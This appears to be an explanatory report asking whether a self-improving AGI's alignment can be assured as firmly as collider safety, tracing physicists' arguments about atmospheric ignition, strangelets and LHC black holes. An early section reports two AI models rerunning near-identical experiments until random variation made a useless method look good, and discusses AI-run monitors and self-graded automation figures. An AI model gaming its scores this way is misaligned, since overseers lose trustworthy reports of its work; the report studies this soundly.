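# Can the alignment of a self-improving AGI be assured as firmly as the safety of a particle collider?

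## What is being compared, and where did the question come from?

A particle collider accelerates subatomic particles to nearly the speed of light and makes them collide so that physicists can study what comes out. Before the largest colliders started, some people feared that a collision might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Physicists responded with published arguments based on measured physical laws and on cosmic rays, the fast particles from space that have struck planets and stars for billions of years. Since the 2000s, artificial intelligence researchers have faced a similar fear, that an AI with general abilities might redesign itself, become far more capable than its makers, and pursue aims they never wanted. Whether anyone can give as firm an assurance about such an AI depends on the evidence available in each case and on exactly what is being assured.

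### Terms

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. An example would be a single program that could do the work of a tax lawyer, a structural engineer, and most other professionals as well as they do. The field has not agreed on a definition, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

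Self-improvement means that an AI system changes its own design, or builds its successor, so that the result is more capable. For instance, a model might write better training code, and the model trained with that code might write even better code. Yampolskiy and Fox's *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Companies now use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in two senses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it for any process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI, and by that definition it has already begun.

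An AI system is aligned if its aims and behaviour are those its designers intended, even in situations nobody tested. Owen and Bye (2026) describe a small alignment failure in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They asked two models to invent a better training method. When the models made little progress, both reran near-identical experiments until random variation made a useless method look good, although their transcripts show that they recognised the effect on their scores. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

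Assurance is confidence that a system will not cause a stated harm, justified in a way that others can inspect. A bridge designer offers assurance by publishing the load calculations so that a second engineer can redo them, not just by feeling sure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, the operator of an offshore oil platform might list each hazard, the safeguard against it, and the tests that show the safeguard works.

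### How much AI research AI systems already do

By the laboratories' own figures, AI does a large share of their AI development. Anthropic reports that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic also rated Claude as "leading" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means that the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and the company found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy. OpenAI estimates that its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

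They need some discounting. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of its rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate. METR, an independent research organisation, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's main finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), mostly because of AI, with human researchers still in control. Owen and Bye, who work with the research group Epoch AI, found weaker performance in their test. They gave each of two models 3,000 hours of processor time to match an innovation from a recent paper that neither had seen. The better model achieved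 about 15% of the paper's gain, after a correction for its slower training. So AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors, but they don't yet do it fully autonomously, which is the possibility that worries people most.

### Three claims about safety

People who say that a machine is safe may mean that it cannot cause harm. A one-litre bottle of water, for example, cannot flood a house because it does not hold enough water. A claim this strong needs a law that covers every case, and nobody has such a law for the aims of an AI. Yampolskiy and Fox point out that AIXI, the best-known theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent, works for any goal it is given. High intelligence alone therefore does not rule out harmful aims.

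A weaker claim allows that harm is possible but puts its probability below a stated number, called a risk bound. Aviation regulators, for example, expect an airliner's maker to show that a catastrophic failure of one of its systems will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. An estimate differs from a bound because an expert whose best guess is one in a billion has not necessarily ruled out one in a thousand.

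The claim that no harm has occurred so far is weaker still. A clean record can support a bound on risk, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discussed them with several critics in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He said that if each trial were an independent draw from the same barrel, then after 1,000 trials without a failure he would trust the next one to have a less than 1-in-1,000 chance of failing.

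This is about right as an estimate but too strong as a bound. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, then after *n* trials without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is 1/(*n* + 2), which for 1,000 trials is 1 in 1,002. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *n* = 1,000, this drops to 5% when *p* reaches about 0.3%. At the usual 95% level of confidence, a thousand clean trials therefore exclude failure rates above roughly 1 in 330, but not lower ones.

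Yudkowsky's own worry was that ten thousand runs in simulation and one in the real world do not all come from the same distribution, because the circumstances of the last run differ. Self-improvement makes this worse, since each time the system rewrites itself, the existing tests are of an earlier version. He called every such change a potentially critical failure.

Current data from the laboratories are mostly of this weakest sort. Raj reports that an automatic monitor at Anthropic checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. That figure counts only what the monitor caught, so it can't be used to set an upper limit on the harmful actions it missed.

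### Origins among the designers of AGI

In the early 2000s AGI was a small field, and several of its members meant to write an AGI themselves. Yudkowsky had been one of them. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) he recalls reviewing in late 2002 the AI designs he had proposed in 1997, and concluding that the risk he had been willing to take would have killed him. He adopted a rule: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." Other designers told him that they did not know their plans could *not* work. He thought they had the burden of proof backwards. In his view, safe designs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so a designer who does not understand the problem should expect to produce an unsafe one.

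Yudkowsky's standard of "positive knowledge" is somewhat weaker than a demand that failure be impossible. When Jacob Steinhardt, one of the critics in the MIRI conversation, pressed him on numbers, Yudkowsky said he would gladly accept a 99.999% chance that the system works. But he did not believe that statistical testing could justify even 90%.

Commenters on the 2008 essay objected at once. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, thought that anyone who tries to solve safety without a concrete AGI design will probably overlook important things. He added that solving safety would take longer than building the first AGI, so the careful team would be unlikely to finish first. Another commenter replied that finishing sooner is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Legg's point about the race concerns what a prudent developer should do, not whether a given system is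 safe. His point about missing designs is more fundamental, because it is hard to inspect the safety of a machine that nobody has yet specified.

Others expected good behaviour to follow from good engineering or ordinary incentives. Richard Loosemore, another AGI designer of the period, held that the right kind of motivation system would make benign behaviour overwhelmingly likely. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Yampolskiy and Fox quote, thought law and trade could keep even very capable robots peaceful, whatever they wanted. Yampolskiy and Fox replied that law works on those who fear punishment or need what others offer, and that an AI far more powerful than people would do neither. They wanted a system that would provably keep its values through thousands of generations of self-improvement. They acknowledged that some AGI researchers, including Legg and Ben Goertzel, had argued that this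 problem has no solution, or none that anyone could prove correct.

The same division appeared a few years later in the MIRI conversation. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because nobody understood how some of its components worked. Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built in from the start. He described a sliding scale on which developers who have done more technical safety research beforehand can add safety later. The underlying dispute is about which standard of safety to demand.

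### Why a collider?

Most dangerous machines do only local damage when they fail, and engineers learn from the failures. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI compared building a safe AI to sending a robot to Mars, where failure is so expensive that engineers combine proofs, tests and spare hardware. But engineers survive the loss of a Mars probe and can build another. The collider is a closer match because the feared harm would reach everyone on Earth, including people who had no say in the experiment. Nobody could repeat the trial after a bad result, so there can be no accident statistics for the event itself, and the case for safety has to be good enough before the machine is switched on.

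In both fields, the people who judge the risk are also largely the people who want the machine. Few outsiders know enough particle physics to check a collider's safety argument. With AI, outsiders lack access to information as much as expertise. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that public information about the automation of AI research depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. The 26% figure has this weakness too. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude model grade the level of automation, so the company's product graded its own contribution. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the existing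 data consist mainly of capability benchmarks, which may not show whether human oversight can keep pace. METR's study is a partial exception, and Anthropic says it will bring in independent evaluators.

Steinhardt noticed a weakness in the comparison when Muehlhauser brought up Mars. Engineers can make a space probe reliable partly because its surroundings are restricted: "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff." The same is true of a collider, where beams of known particles meet at known energies inside a vacuum pipe. But an AGI would act among people, companies and other computers, and would change as it went. Physicists could also point to collisions of comparable energy that have occurred in nature since long before humans existed, whereas there is no earlier self-improving AGI to examine.

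## How did physicists argue that their machines could not destroy the world?

Physicists have written safety arguments of this kind about nuclear explosions, a collider at Brookhaven in New York State, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The available evidence grew stronger each time. For the oldest argument, about nuclear explosions, physicists had no natural collisions to draw on.

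### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build nuclear weapons, were discussing whether the heat of an atomic explosion could fuse light atomic nuclei. Edward Teller asked whether the heat could also fuse the nitrogen in the air. Each fusion would release energy that could set off more fusions, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, recalled in a 1991 interview that Robert Oppenheimer had called this "a terrible possibility", according to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*.

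Several theorists worked on the problem during the war. In August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in the Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. The first test had taken place a year earlier, so LA-602 is a record of how the physicists reasoned but was not the basis for the decision to go ahead.

The argument compares two rates, much as one might explain why damp wood won't stay alight. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy appears as fast-moving fragments, which collide with the particles around them and keep the air hot. Some of that energy passes to electrons. An electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off radiation, and because air is very transparent to this radiation, the energy leaves the hot region. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains at least as much energy as it loses. Konopinski,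 Marvin and Teller therefore calculated a safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy produced per second

Any value above 1 means that the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. In their worst case, any two nuclei that came into contact reacted, and each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). An explosion over the sea could fill the air with steam, so they also considered the hydrogen in it and concluded that it would add little to the energy they had already assumed.

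Even with these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, falling to a factor of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly a hundred billion degrees. To heat the air that much, a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then under consideration. Even with such a bomb, electrons would lose additional energy to the escaping light.

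A factor of 1.6 would be a thin margin if it were a best estimate. It is reassuring only because the inputs were too pessimistic, so the argument depends on whether Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had been pessimistic about everything that mattered, and they were not certain that they had. The abstract of LA-602 calls a chain reaction in air "impossible", but the report's last page allows for a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. It adds that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere disastrously. The report concludes that its argument is complex and that "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

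### Compton's three in a million

People often cite a probability when they tell this story. Arthur Compton, who directed another of the project's laboratories, discussed Teller's idea with Oppenheimer in Michigan in 1942 and described the episode to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. Some accounts of what he told her give a chance of three in a million, and others give one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The accounts also differ on whether the figure was the calculated risk or the level of risk at which Compton would have stopped the project.

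In the passage that Today I Found Out reproduces, Buck writes that Compton would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been greater than "three in one million". She adds that calculation gave a figure "slightly less", so the interview is also the source of the idea that somebody calculated the risk. Nothing in the passage supports "one in three million".

The threshold is easier to believe than the calculated result. LA-602 contains no probability. To derive one from its safety factor, the physicists would have needed to know how likely their assumptions were to be wrong by a factor of 1.6 or more in the dangerous direction. Bethe said that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. When a radiation physicist repeated Compton's figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

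In a March 1946 article, Bethe (1946) took the concern about chain reactions in air and water more seriously, calling it "very well taken" and in need of detailed examination. Yet according to Nautilus, he told an interviewer in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". He may well have meant both, since a physicist can think an idea is wrong and still want to check the calculations. But if Bethe was right, Compton was setting a limit on the risk of something that could not happen.

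### Strangelets

Accelerator physicists faced a similar fear in the 1970s. The Bevalac, a machine at Berkeley in California, fired atomic nuclei at targets to compress nuclear matter, and some theorists had suggested that very dense nuclear matter might be more stable than the ordinary kind. If so, a speck of it might grow by absorbing everything around it. Kapusta's *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) recounts that a committee met behind closed doors and delivered a one-page report in May 1979. The laboratory relied on that report to go ahead with an upgrade for heavier nuclei. When Kapusta later asked the director's office for a copy, it could not find one. The committee may have been right, but hardly anyone outside it could have checked its reasoning.

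Twenty years later, the physicists at Brookhaven worked in the open. Their Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would collide gold nuclei at much higher energies, and the fear was now about strangelets. Protons and neutrons are made of smaller particles called up and down quarks. A third type, the strange quark, is heavier, and particles that contain it normally decay within about a nanosecond. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of roughly equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks. Some theorists have speculated that a strangelet with ten or more times the mass of a proton might not decay, and might convert any ordinary matter it touched into more strange matter.

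For this to destroy the Earth, stable or very long-lived strangelets would have to exist, and a collision would have to produce one. The strangelet would probably also need a negative charge, because ordinary nuclei are positive and would repel a positive one (although the physicist Adrian Kent noted that positive strangelets might still grow if something carried them into the Sun). Theorists thought each of these conditions unlikely, but they could not calculate the properties of strange matter from first principles, and nobody had proved that the charge must be positive. So the RHIC reviewers looked for evidence that did not depend on such a calculation.

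Wit Busza and colleagues pointed to natural collisions between heavy nuclei on the Moon. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), the later safety report for the LHC, summarizes their argument. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its surface directly. Some of these rays are iron nuclei, and they have been hitting iron in the lunar soil for billions of years at energies equal to or above those of the accelerators. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

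This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that collisions between iron nuclei are enough like collisions between gold nuclei, which are more than three times as heavy. The second is a particular spread of speeds for strangelets made on the Moon. Busza and colleagues had to assume this because such a strangelet would fly off in the direction of the incoming cosmic ray, and collisions with lunar matter might break it up before it slowed down enough to grow.

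Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz avoided making an assumption about speed by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in interstellar space. Physicists know how often this happens. Any strangelets from these collisions would end up in newly forming stars, and if they grew there, the stars would explode. Astronomers have not seen such explosions. This argument does assume that the strangelets last until a star forms. The two arguments together are stronger than either alone, because each depends on an assumption that the other doesn't need.

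### From an argument to a measurement

Once RHIC was running, its data could test some of these assumptions. RHIC collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, as well as gold, and Ellis and colleagues report that the same model described the particles from both. The measured speeds were spread about as widely as Busza and colleagues had assumed, or more widely.

RHIC data also supported a separate argument based on heat. A temperature of some tens of billions of degrees would break a strangelet apart, and RHIC collisions produce matter at about 1.6 trillion degrees. Busza and colleagues had compared the chance of making a strangelet there to the chance of making an ice cube in a furnace.

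Ellis and colleagues put numbers on this comparison for the LHC, which also collides heavy nuclei. In the standard thermal model, each proton or neutron added to a nucleus multiplies its abundance by about e<sup>−*m*/*T*</sup>, where *m* is the particle's mass (939 MeV) and *T* is the temperature (165 MeV). This factor is roughly 1/300. For an ordinary nucleus of ten protons and neutrons, they calculate a combined factor of 3 × 10<sup>−25</sup>. They expected about 10<sup>10</sup> suitable collisions over the life of the LHC, each with a few hundred protons and neutrons, and conclude that the chance of making even one such nucleus in this way is about 10<sup>−13</sup>. Multiplying their inputs gives a result closer to 10<sup>−12</sup>, but the difference hardly matters here. A strangelet should be harder to make than an ordinary nucleus, so its chance would be lower still.

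This calculation is only as reliable as the thermal model, but anyone with the data can check the model's predictions. Ellis and colleagues noted that a thousand LHC collisions would be enough for a first test. CERN's *The safety of the LHC* reports that the first heavy-ion data, in 2011, confirmed the main ingredients of the calculation.

A direct search for strangelets could not have given as much confidence as the arguments from the model, the Moon and the stars. STAR, one of the RHIC experiments, looked for strangelets and found none, which meant that fewer than one in a million head-on gold collisions had produced one. A rate just under that limit would still give almost ten thousand strangelets in 10<sup>10</sup> collisions.

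### The cosmic-ray argument in numbers

The LHC was designed to collide protons with energies of 7 trillion electronvolts (TeV) each, making 14 TeV available in each collision. This is far more than any earlier accelerator could reach, but cosmic-ray collisions routinely exceed it.

The comparison needs a correction because a cosmic ray hits a target at rest. Most of its energy carries the debris forward, and only a small part can create new particles. To match a collision energy *E*, a cosmic-ray proton striking a proton at rest needs an energy of about *E*<sup>2</sup>/(2*m*), where *m* is the proton's mass in units of energy. For 14 TeV, this is about 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts. The most energetic cosmic rays on record reach around 10<sup>20</sup> electronvolts.

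Ellis and colleagues then counted how many sufficiently energetic cosmic rays have hit the Earth:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cosmic rays above 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts, per square centimetre per second | 5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| Surface of the Earth | 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> square centimetres |
| Age of the Earth | 4.5 billion years, or 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds |
| Such cosmic rays since the Earth formed | more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
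| Collisions planned at the LHC's two largest detectors | 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Equivalent LHC programmes on Earth so far | about 100,000 |

The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so cosmic rays striking it have produced the equivalent of about a billion LHC programmes. With around 10<sup>11</sup> stars in the galaxy and 10<sup>11</sup> galaxies in the visible universe, the total is about 10<sup>31</sup> programmes, and it grows by about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> every second.

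These figures assume that the cosmic rays are single protons. If they are heavier nuclei, each proton or neutron carries only a share of the energy, and the count falls by a factor roughly equal to the number of protons and neutrons in the nucleus. In the extreme case of all iron nuclei, which have 56, the Earth's total would drop from 100,000 to about 2,000. CERN's public summary gives "about a million" for the Earth, ten times the figure in the safety report, without explaining the difference. The conclusion holds for any of these numbers.

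For some hazards, this count is almost the whole argument. One fear was that empty space might not be in its most stable state, and that a collision could create a bubble of a more stable state, which would expand and destroy everything in its path. If such a bubble could form at the LHC, cosmic-ray collisions would have produced one somewhere long ago, and it would by now have spread through a large part of the visible universe, however fast it was travelling when it formed. Magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, might under some theories break up protons. They would interact so strongly with matter that the Earth would stop even fast-moving ones, so any that cosmic rays had made would still be here.

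### The gap: slow black holes

The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions shows little about the danger from an object that passes through the Earth when it is fast and could do harm only if it stayed. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, whatever they create keeps the cosmic ray's forward momentum. A 14 TeV object created this way would have more than 7,000 times its rest energy and could pass right through the Earth and out into space. At the LHC, two beams with equal and opposite momentum meet head-on, so a new object may come out much more slowly. If it moves at less than 11 kilometres a second, the Earth's gravity will hold it.

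People worried that the LHC might create a microscopic black hole. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, it cannot, because gravity between particles is far too weak. But some speculative theories add extra dimensions of space that make gravity strong at very short distances, and if one of them is right, the LHC might produce black holes.

The physicists' safety argument about microscopic black holes changed over the years. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that their 1999 assurances proved substantially mistaken, and that a CERN group relied in 2003 on Hawking radiation. Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s that black holes give off particles and shrink through this process. A microscopic one should vanish almost at once, but no experiment has detected Hawking radiation directly. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the physicist William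 Unruh's writings weakened the 2003 argument, and how questions from journalists and the public led CERN's management to set up a new safety group in 2007. Ellis and colleagues were its members.

The new group still expected black holes to decay, and had a second reason that did not depend on Hawking's calculation. If two quarks can merge into a black hole, the ordinary rules of quantum mechanics allow the black hole to turn back into quarks. The decisive work was a separate paper, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, in which Giddings and Mangano (2008) supposed that all the arguments for decay were wrong and asked what would happen to the Earth.

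The first argument relied on electric charge. Colliding quarks are charged, so most black holes they produced would start out charged too, and physicists understand well how matter slows a charged object. The Earth would stop charged black holes made by cosmic rays with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Both have survived for billions of years, so charged black holes are harmless or do not form.

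This leaves black holes that are both stable and electrically neutral. Such a black hole could exist only if the laws of physics prevented Hawking radiation but still allowed the black hole to lose its charge, although both processes rest on similar quantum principles. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but they could not strictly exclude one. A neutral black hole would hit only about one particle on its way through the Earth, and even the Sun would not stop it, so they had to find denser objects that would.

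### White dwarfs and neutron stars

A white dwarf is the remnant of a star that has used up its fuel. It has about the mass of the Sun packed into a ball the size of the Earth. A black hole crossing one meets nearly two million times as much matter as it would crossing the Earth. If cosmic rays can make stable black holes, some of those black holes should have stopped inside white dwarfs and begun to absorb them.

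How quickly a black hole would grow depends on the extra dimensions. Gravity would be unusually strong only up to a certain distance, which Giddings and Mangano call the crossover radius. A larger radius lets a black hole pull in more matter and grow faster. For a black hole inside the Earth, they assumed the fastest possible growth and found that, if the crossover radius is below about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), the black hole would still need longer than the remaining life of the Sun to do any damage. For a black hole inside a dense star, they assumed the slowest possible growth and found that, if the radius is above about 15 ångströms, the black hole would have destroyed the star long before the star reached the ages that astronomers observe. Together the two results cover every possible crossover radius, and both apply between 15 and 200 ångströms.

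The second result requires that cosmic rays make black holes on white dwarfs, that the stars stop these black holes, and that the black holes then grow quickly. To estimate how many would be made, Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst case, in which all cosmic rays are iron nuclei. Even then, a single white dwarf would collect more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years, excluding those that crossed too little of the star to stop.

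Whether a white dwarf can stop a black hole depends on the number of extra dimensions. With one or two, a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun can stop even the heaviest black holes that the LHC might make. With three, the star needs to be about 10% heavier. With four or more, the heaviest black holes could escape from any white dwarf the physicists considered, but gravity would be so weak at ordinary distances that a black hole would take around 100 billion years to grow inside the Earth.

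A black hole large enough to draw in matter as a continuous flow would consume a white dwarf about 19,000 times faster than it would consume the Earth. So if one could destroy the Earth within five billion years, it would destroy a white dwarf in less than 300,000 years. Giddings and Mangano list eight suitable stars that are much older than that, with ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. They had to choose stars with weak magnetic fields, because incoming cosmic rays lose their energy in a strong field. One of the stars, WD1236-495, has 1.1 times the mass of the Sun and is at least about a billion years old.

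Neutron stars are denser still and would stop any of these black holes, but their magnetic fields are so strong that many cosmic rays would lose too much energy on the way in. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars with ordinary companion stars. Cosmic rays can create black holes when they hit the companion, and a neutral black hole can then reach the neutron star because magnetism doesn't affect it. Over a billion years, a typical pair gives the neutron star the equivalent of about two million years of full exposure. Even if only a tenth of the cosmic rays were protons, the neutron star should have received around ten of the heaviest black holes, and the argument requires only one.

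Giddings and Mangano trusted the neutron-star argument less, so they used it only to support their main argument, which relied on white dwarfs. If nearly all high-energy cosmic rays are heavy nuclei, the expected number of black holes made on neutron stars is too low for the argument to work. High-energy neutrinos, which magnetic fields do not affect, should also have made plenty of black holes there, but in 2008 nobody had measured how many of these neutrinos there are.

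They concluded that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from such black holes. Ellis and colleagues wrote that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat" from the LHC. Neither team gave a probability of disaster. Their conclusions are closest to the strongest of the three safety claims in the previous section, that the machine cannot cause the harm. Both conclusions depend on the underlying physics and observations being right.

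### What made these arguments possible

All of the arguments relied on laws that physicists had tested in other settings. Nobody knew what the inside of a microscopic black hole would be like, but this mattered little because the black hole could grow only by pulling in matter from distances much larger than itself, where the physics is familiar. Physicists could also use known laws to work out which assumptions were cautious. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could choose a reaction rate that was too high because they knew a higher rate was more dangerous. An unknown quantity is much harder to handle when nobody can say which value would be the worst case.

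Black holes and strangelets are also passive, in that they do not plan, learn, or behave differently because someone is studying them. They would follow the same laws inside a white dwarf as inside a detector, so physicists could use evidence from one place to predict what would happen in another, as long as they corrected for differences such as speed.

The reviewers also worked through a definite list of hazards. Ellis and colleagues examined vacuum bubbles, magnetic monopoles, black holes and strangelets, which they considered all the speculative dangers then in the scientific literature. CERN later answered questions about runaway fusion in the block that absorbs the used beam and about an explosion in the liquid helium that cools the magnets. Such a list can omit a hazard, and the cosmic-ray argument partly makes up for this because it also covers dangers that nobody has thought of.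 However, it covers only those that would have shown themselves when the collision products were moving fast, so slow black holes needed a separate argument.

Finally, the collider physicists could use the results of an enormous number of natural trials without taking any risk. A thousand trials without a failure cannot rule out rare failures, but the Earth alone has been through the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes, and the visible universe through 10<sup>31</sup>. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had no similar trials to count for the atmosphere, which is probably one reason they ended by asking for more work.

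## How far can a physics safety argument itself be trusted?

The collider physicists could draw on tested laws and on billions of years of natural collisions, but they still made mistakes, some of them in sentences meant to reassure the public. Critics have looked hardest at the safety case for RHIC, especially two 1999 papers on strangelets, one by Busza and three colleagues and the other by Dar, De Rujula and Heinz.

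Both teams argued from theory that a dangerous strangelet is very unlikely to exist, and both used the cosmic-ray argument to set a bound on the risk. Kent (2000) asked in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* whether those bounds alone could justify switching the collider on, and found that the physicists had misinterpreted their numbers.

### What the Moon's survival rules out

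Busza and colleagues compared ten years of RHIC collisions with 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays hitting the Moon. In the first version of their paper, their more cautious assumptions showed only that the chance of destroying the Earth was below about 1 in 10,000. They wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent replied that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure.

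Let *p* be the chance that RHIC makes a dangerous strangelet during its ten years. On the most cautious assumptions, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 × *p* of them on the Moon, so the chance that the Moon would still exist is roughly

e<sup>−10,000*p*</sup>

If *p* is close to 1, this number begins with more than four thousand zeros after the decimal point, so the Moon's survival all but rules out a near-certain disaster. But if *p* is 1 in 10,000, the Moon had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. Excluding a value of *p* with 95% confidence requires an expected number of about three strangelets on the Moon, which raises the bound to 3 in 10,000.

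Dar, De Rujula and Heinz made a related mistake. They put an upper bound of 1 in 500 million on the risk of disaster for each year of running, and concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Over that period, that bound would allow a 63% chance of disaster. Busza and colleagues then described the same result as 100 million times lower than safety required. If the risk were 100 million times higher, it would be 1 in 5 per year, and RHIC would probably destroy the Earth within a few years.

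After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues revised their paper. They refined the calculation, which tightened the bound to about 1 in 100,000. They also dropped the word "comfortable" and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response but was less happy with the public side of it. As he understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the strength of the original arguments, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the unamended version.

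Some accounts give the two bounds as 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000. Those figures come from earlier versions of Kent's paper, including the 2002 revision, which doubled the probabilities by mistake. The legal scholar Eric Johnson repeated the first figure in *The Black Hole Case*. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, recounts that he later tried to derive it and could not. He asked Kent, who corrected the paper in 2015.

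### How small is small enough?

Kent multiplied each bound by the world's population, which was then about 6 billion. The result is the expected number of deaths if the true risk were as high as the bound allows.

| Bound for ten years of RHIC | Highest chance allowed | Expected deaths at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues (revised), least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
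| Busza and colleagues (revised), intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Busza and colleagues (revised), most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

None of these numbers is a forecast. Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero, and is exactly zero if current theory is right. He argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people in some ordinary way, such as a radiation leak. Societies usually treat one huge loss as at least as bad as the same number of deaths spread out, so a 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone should be no easier to accept. De Rujula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population.

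Kent then worked out what risk limit a consistent policy would require. Under British guidelines for nuclear waste, operators were to keep reducing a risk until it fell below one in a million per year, for events that would typically kill fewer than ten people. The world's population is about a billion times larger than a group of five, so the matching limit for killing everyone is a billion times lower, at 10<sup>−15</sup> per year. If future people count equally, the limit falls further. Kent supposed that 10 billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years. That makes 10<sup>17</sup> lives, about ten million times the number alive today, which lowers the limit to 10<sup>−22</sup> per year.

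Kent considered the objection that his figures ignore the benefits of the research, which might justify a higher risk. He partly agreed, but pointed out that a risk worth taking is not necessarily negligible, and the physicists had claimed that theirs was. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed an "asteroid test", which would accept any man-made risk well below the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about 10<sup>−9</sup> per year. Kent answered that a factory that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would not be excused by the fact that many more die naturally.

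A third objection is that such strict limits would stop all sorts of human activity. Kent thought it premature to worry about this, and said that more research before RHIC started could have tightened its bounds considerably. He is probably right about RHIC. But even with more cosmic-ray data, nobody can be sure enough of an argument to meet a limit of 10<sup>−15</sup>.

### The physicists' answer

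The reviewers replied that the bounds were not their main argument. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza and his co-authors wrote that the disasters were "firmly excluded by compelling arguments based on well-established physical laws". On this view, the bounds from the Moon were an extra check, so it mattered little that they were loose.

Kent accepted that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets convincing, and he did not try to refute them. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he noted that the possible flaws he had found in the bounds did not affect those arguments. Experiments also fit the theory. Kapusta reports that Jack Sandweiss, one of Busza's co-authors, had led a search for strangelets at an older Brookhaven accelerator that fired gold nuclei at fixed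 targets, and that neither his team nor a similar one at CERN found any.

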